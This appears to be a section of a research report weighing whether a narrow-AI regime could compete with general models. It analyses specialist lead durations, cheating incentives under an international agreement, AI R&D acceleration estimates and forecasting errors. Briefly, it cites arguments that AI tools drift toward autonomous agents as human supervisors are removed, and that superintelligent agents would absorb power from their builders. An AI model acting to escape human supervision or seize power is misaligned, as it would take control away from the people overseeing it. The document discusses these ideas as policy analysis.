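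In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for preventing AGI, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. On the essay's website, he says nobody should build such a system until they can guarantee that it is secure. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he recommends building many other kinds of AI that remain human tools.

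Both proposals are looser than a narrow-AI regime. Drexler limits each system's task but not its knowledge, and argues that broad knowledge of the world can improve a translation system. Aguirre's rule seems to allow a general model that answers questions but doesn't act by itself. It also allows a driverless car, which is autonomous but can only drive.

Drexler also wrote before GPT-3, when developers still normally built a separate model for each task. Since then, they have mostly trained general models and adapted them. His picture of many specialized products has partly come true, but a few general models supply most of their ability.

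### Gwern's objection

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't settle for AI that only gives advice. Part of his argument is economic. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, better software can at most double the system's speed. A competitor who removes the supervisor has no such limit. In "advanced chess", where people played with engines' help, human players at first improved the results. By about 2007, Gwern says, human mistakes increasingly decided games.

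The other part of Gwern's argument is that agents can become more capable than tools, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first reached professional level by learning to predict human moves. It became superhuman only after playing against itself. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so Gwern reasons that it should never do worse than a tool.

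This is an argument for agents over tools, not for general models over specialists. AlphaGo was an agent, but it could only play Go. Stockfish also chooses its own moves, but only in chess. A narrow-AI regime could therefore use agents, as long as each kept to one domain.

The cases in this report support Gwern's argument about ability in some domains. OpenAI's o3 learned through trial and error to test its programs, and general models caught up in formal mathematics by repairing their own proofs. But AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast learned from fixed datasets and only make predictions, and no general agent comes close to them. In their domains, general agents have not yet made up for a lack of measurements by acting and experimenting.

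Drexler accepts that speed will favor AI control in missile guidance and financial trading. He doesn't think the same is true of strategy, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader has time to choose among them. Gwern would reply that people who rely on such advice lose the skill to judge it. Advanced chess only partly supports Gwern, because a government, unlike a chess player with one fixed goal, has to decide what it wants.

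*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats Gwern's economic point and adds that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. Aguirre has since questioned whether the race is worth winning. The subtitle of his essay *Control Inversion* says that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

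### One country alone, or the whole world

A single firm or country might stick to narrow AI while its rivals keep building general models. Or the whole world might agree to stick to narrow AI, in which case it matters whether specialized systems can meet most needs and how much anyone would gain by cheating. How long specialized systems have kept their leads in the past is better evidence about some of these possibilities than others.

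**Staying narrow alone.** The lead durations are most useful for this case, because a country's rivals would keep improving general models, as developers did during the 14 leads compared earlier. Suppose a country starts with the best specialized system in each of ten fields. If its systems do as well as those in the comparison, it will still be ahead in about six fields after a year, five after 18 months and four after 31 months. It will also have nothing to offer in fields where nobody has built a specialized system. A firm may find staying narrow easier than a country would, because it can choose a single field where leads last.

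If the world agreed to stop improving general models, specialists would keep their leads over them, so how long those leads lasted in the past matters little here. The important question is whether specialists are good enough for the people who use them. Bridgewater's specialist is more accurate than its investors required, so it would remain useful even if a forbidden general model could have scored higher. For English to Czech in the 2025 translation contest, the best specialist scored higher than the human translator. Gemini scored slightly higher still, but few customers would be worse off without it.

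Covering every task is a bigger problem. Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* that a modern economy has far too many tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that many tasks would change before the work was finished. Drexler's answer is to automate the development of new services. That has become more plausible now that a hobbyist can build a strong chess engine in a week with Claude, but this example relies on a general model.

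*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize, is more optimistic. It predicts that 1,000 narrow networks would outperform one AGI with the same data and computing power, so nobody would bother to use AGI. Like Goldfeder and colleagues' argument, this one depends on equal resources. The entry also claims that a model whose weights don't change after release can't carry out a plan with many stages. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem counts against this, because the agents kept their record of progress outside the model.

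**The temptation to cheat.** A country that secretly builds a general model gains the value that everyone else has given up. A rough formula is:

gain from cheating = (fields overtaken × monthly value of each × months of advantage) − cost of the project − (chance of getting caught × penalty)

Suppose an advantage in each field is worth $1 billion a month and lasts a year. The project costs $10 billion and carries a 50% chance of a $60 billion penalty, so its expected cost is $40 billion. If the secret model overtakes the specialists in four of the ten fields, the country gains $48 billion, for a net gain of $8 billion. If it overtakes them in only two, the country gains $24 billion, for a net loss of $16 billion. An agreement is therefore easier to keep when the specialists' leads are more durable.

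### The value of faster AI research

The formula leaves out faster AI research, which may be the biggest benefit. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

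In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers must improve their methods to double the overall rate of AI progress. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

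Finding better methods also takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, making methods improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much work, the square of the speed-up. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

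If this acceleration compounds, a cheating country's general models could overtake specialized systems in more fields, and sooner, than those systems' past leads suggest. Countries that noticed the cheating late would also find it harder to catch up. A narrow-AI regime might build a specialized system for AI research, but Anthropic's speed-up came from general models.

*Control Inversion* suggests a reason not to cheat. If superintelligent agents take power from whoever builds them, the months of advantage are worth nothing. But a government might believe it could stop before that point. General models have also been very valuable to their owners so far. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

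### The pessimistic argument, step by step

The argument that a narrow-AI regime must fail has four premises:

1. General models overtake specialists within a few years in most fields that matter.
2. Anyone who keeps using the specialists then pays a serious price.
3. Specialists can't regain the lead without help from general models.
4. Someone will break any agreement to stay narrow, because the gains are large and cheating is hard to detect.

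If all four are true, a country that stays narrow alone falls behind, and a worldwide agreement falls apart.

Most of the leads that specialized systems have gained since GPT-4 came out suggest that general models overtake them quickly on work that consists of text or code. That includes a large part of office work, but not weather forecasting or protein structure prediction. Nobody has shown a general model catching up on Bridgewater's private labels, either. How much these exceptions matter depends on the country. One that makes its living from drug design has more reason to rely on specialized systems than one that sells legal and financial services.

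How far overtaken specialists lag behind general models varies a great deal. In 2025, the best translation specialists tied with the best general model in Italian but trailed it by 14 points in Icelandic. Some overtaken specialists are still worth using because they are cheap. A country restricted to narrow AI would probably lose more on all the tasks for which it has no specialist than on those where its specialists have been overtaken.

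The evidence that specialized systems need general models is mixed. Stockfish, AlphaFold and GraphCast didn't need them. But when specialized systems regained a lead in language tasks, they usually did so by starting from a newer general model. Older-style translation systems, built from scratch, did badly in 2025. One exception is the simple statistical method that beat GPT-4 at finding names in financial agreements. A narrow-AI regime could get a lot of use out of such methods, but only on small, fixed tasks.

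None of the cases tests whether countries would cheat. Training a leading model takes so many chips that it is hard to hide, but better methods are easier to hide. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, so inspectors who only counted chips could miss much of the progress. A country could also start from open-weight models it had downloaded before the agreement.

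The argument is therefore strong against a country that restricts itself to narrow AI while others don't, and that depends on work with text. The case against a worldwide agreement rests mostly on the premise about cheating, which we can't confirm or refute from the history of specialized systems' leads over general models.

### What fine-tuned specialists don't show

Under a strict narrow-AI regime, developers couldn't build specialists from general models, so the success of such specialists doesn't show what the regime could achieve. The table sorts the 14 leads by how developers built the specialist. A plus sign again marks an ongoing lead.

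| How developers built the specialist | Leads, in months |
|---|---|
| From scratch | BloombergGPT (1–2), AlphaCode (31–35), dedicated translation systems (58–69), Stockfish (48+), Pangu-Weather (48+), AlphaFold 2 (72+) |
| From a general model | Med-PaLM (3), Med-PaLM 2 (6), o1-ioi (5), Bridgewater's document sorter (5+), text-to-SQL model (3+) |
| Mixed or undisclosed | OpenEvidence (5+), AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (12), trained Lean provers (18) |

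Every specialist built from scratch except BloombergGPT has led for at least 31 months, while no adapted general model has led for much more than six. This seems encouraging for a narrow-AI regime, because the kind of specialist it could build has led the longest.

Timing again probably explains most of the difference. Except for BloombergGPT, the systems built from scratch had taken the lead by November 2022, and the adapted models all came later. AlphaCode's lead also includes the period of AlphaCode 2, which came out of Google's Gemini project.

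The case against a narrow-AI regime is also weakened by the fact that some specialized systems were built on general models. Med-PaLM and o1-ioi were older general models with additions, and newer general models quickly overtook them. A strict regime would have neither these systems nor the models that overtook them, so their short leads are little evidence of how competitive it would be.

A fair test would use today's methods to train a specialized language model from scratch, without any general text or output from general models. BloombergGPT comes closest, but about half of its training corpus was general text. A regime that banned general text as well as general models might not be able to build a system that understands a doctor's question. Drexler's version avoids this problem by allowing broad knowledge and restricting only the task.

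### Keeping today's general models but banning stronger ones

A more practical regime would leave existing general models legal and ban stronger ones. It could do little about the existing open-weight models anyway, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Under this rule, specialists would do well. The rate at which general models improve (g in the earlier formula, T = L / (g − s)) would fall to zero, so a specialist that is ahead would stay ahead. Open-weight models, which trail the closed ones by a few months, would also have time to reach the legal limit. Makers of specialists could then start from a base as strong as any on the market, and a team that added even a few points through training would have the best system in its field.

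In practice g wouldn't be quite zero, because better prompts or scaffolds can get more out of an unchanged model, as Medprompt and LEAP showed. The regime would have to decide whether a much better scaffold counts as a stronger model. A limit on training compute would be easier to enforce than a limit on ability, but developers would be able to do more within the compute limit as methods improved.

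Under this rule, the world would lose whatever stronger general models would have added, and that loss can't be measured from past leads. The rule would also barely change the position of a country that limited itself to narrow AI on its own, since its rivals would still move ahead.

### Using general models only to build specialists

Another possible rule would let developers use general models, including new ones, only to build specialists. There is good evidence that this would produce strong specialists. General models helped to build the chess engine Sable, the chess puzzle solver C1 and NVIDIA's contest programmer. As general models improved, so would the specialists, and each one would cost less to build. This approach resembles Drexler's idea of a service that develops new services, and it is the best answer to Bostrom's worry about the number of tasks.

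Somebody would still own the general models. A company allowed to use one to build a specialized legal system could also use it to do the legal work directly, and an outsider would find it hard to tell. The rule would also permit AI research, since building AI systems is the permitted use. Developers could therefore keep using general models for the work that METR found was speeding up progress, even though customers would have no access to them.

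Regulators would also have to check that the finished specialists were narrow. Calpha, the protein model built on Qwen, kept most of its broad knowledge after protein training. Drexler suggests limiting a system by, for example, restricting the information it learns from or compressing it into a smaller model. C1 shows that a small model can become good at one task, but its makers weren't trying to remove its other abilities.

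### How to make a forecast

To estimate how long a specialist will stay ahead, a forecaster can start with past leads in similar domains. Dividing the number of leads that ended by the total months that specialists led gives a rough monthly risk of a lead ending. In finance and medicine, three leads ended over a combined 23 months, or about 13% a month. The table uses the lower figure where a lead has a range.

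| Domains | Leads that ended | Total months of leads | Monthly risk | Chance of lasting a year | The same, if the risk doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and medicine | 3 | 23 | 13% | 19% | 3% |
| Programming, mathematics and translation | 5 | 124 | 4% | 61% | 37% |
| Chess, weather and protein structure | 0 | 168 | Below about 1.8% | At least 80% | At least 64% |

No lead in the last group has ended, so the table gives an upper limit on the monthly risk of one ending. If that risk were higher than 1.8%, the chance of seeing no endings in 168 months would be less than 5%. All these figures are rough, because the groups are small and it is easy to sort domains into fast and slow ones once the results are known.

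The last column allows for faster progress. All eight finished leads had ended by January 2026, so they mostly predate the acceleration that METR found. If general models improve twice as fast and a specialist stays the same, the specialist's lead lasts half as long, which is the same as doubling the monthly risk.

Developers of specialized systems can also use AI to work faster, but this only partly protects their lead. Suppose a specialized system leads by 8 points and gains 10 points a year, while general models gain 14. The gap closes by 4 points a year, so the lead lasts two years. If both improve twice as fast, the gap closes by 8 points a year and the lead lasts one year. If only the general models speed up, it lasts about five months.

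Doubling the risk may be too much. Lorica reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fall to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some acceleration has wider support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

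The right adjustment also depends on which models matter to the decision-maker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could be consistent with progress having jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration is stronger when unreleased models are included. A hospital choosing a product can use a smaller adjustment because it only has to consider models it can buy, while a government worried about a rival's secret model should use a larger one.

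Most of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the adjustment fits mathematics and programming best, and weather and protein structure less well. In those last two fields, a forecaster should watch for developers adding measurements and specialized components to general models instead of assuming that general progress will be enough.

### Correcting for forecasters' past mistakes

Forecasters have mostly expected too little from AI. When Todd scored predictions against the past 18 months of progress, superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd made the same mistake as the experts:

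| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of a survey of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

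Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd also expected scores to rise by a steady number of points, when a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

A general model's low score on a task is a poor reason to think that a specialized system's lead is safe. If the general model's score rises from 5% to 10% in six months, a forecaster who adds 5 points every six months expects 25% after another 18 months, while one who doubles the score each time expects 80%. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%.

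Forecasters risk overcorrecting. AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress on its numerical forecasts at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. Todd estimates 70% to 90%. He also thinks his own revenue forecast for 2026 may be too high, and most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or GDP by now. The record therefore supports earlier dates for when general models will match a specialized system on a test, but gives much less reason to expect that system's users to switch as quickly.
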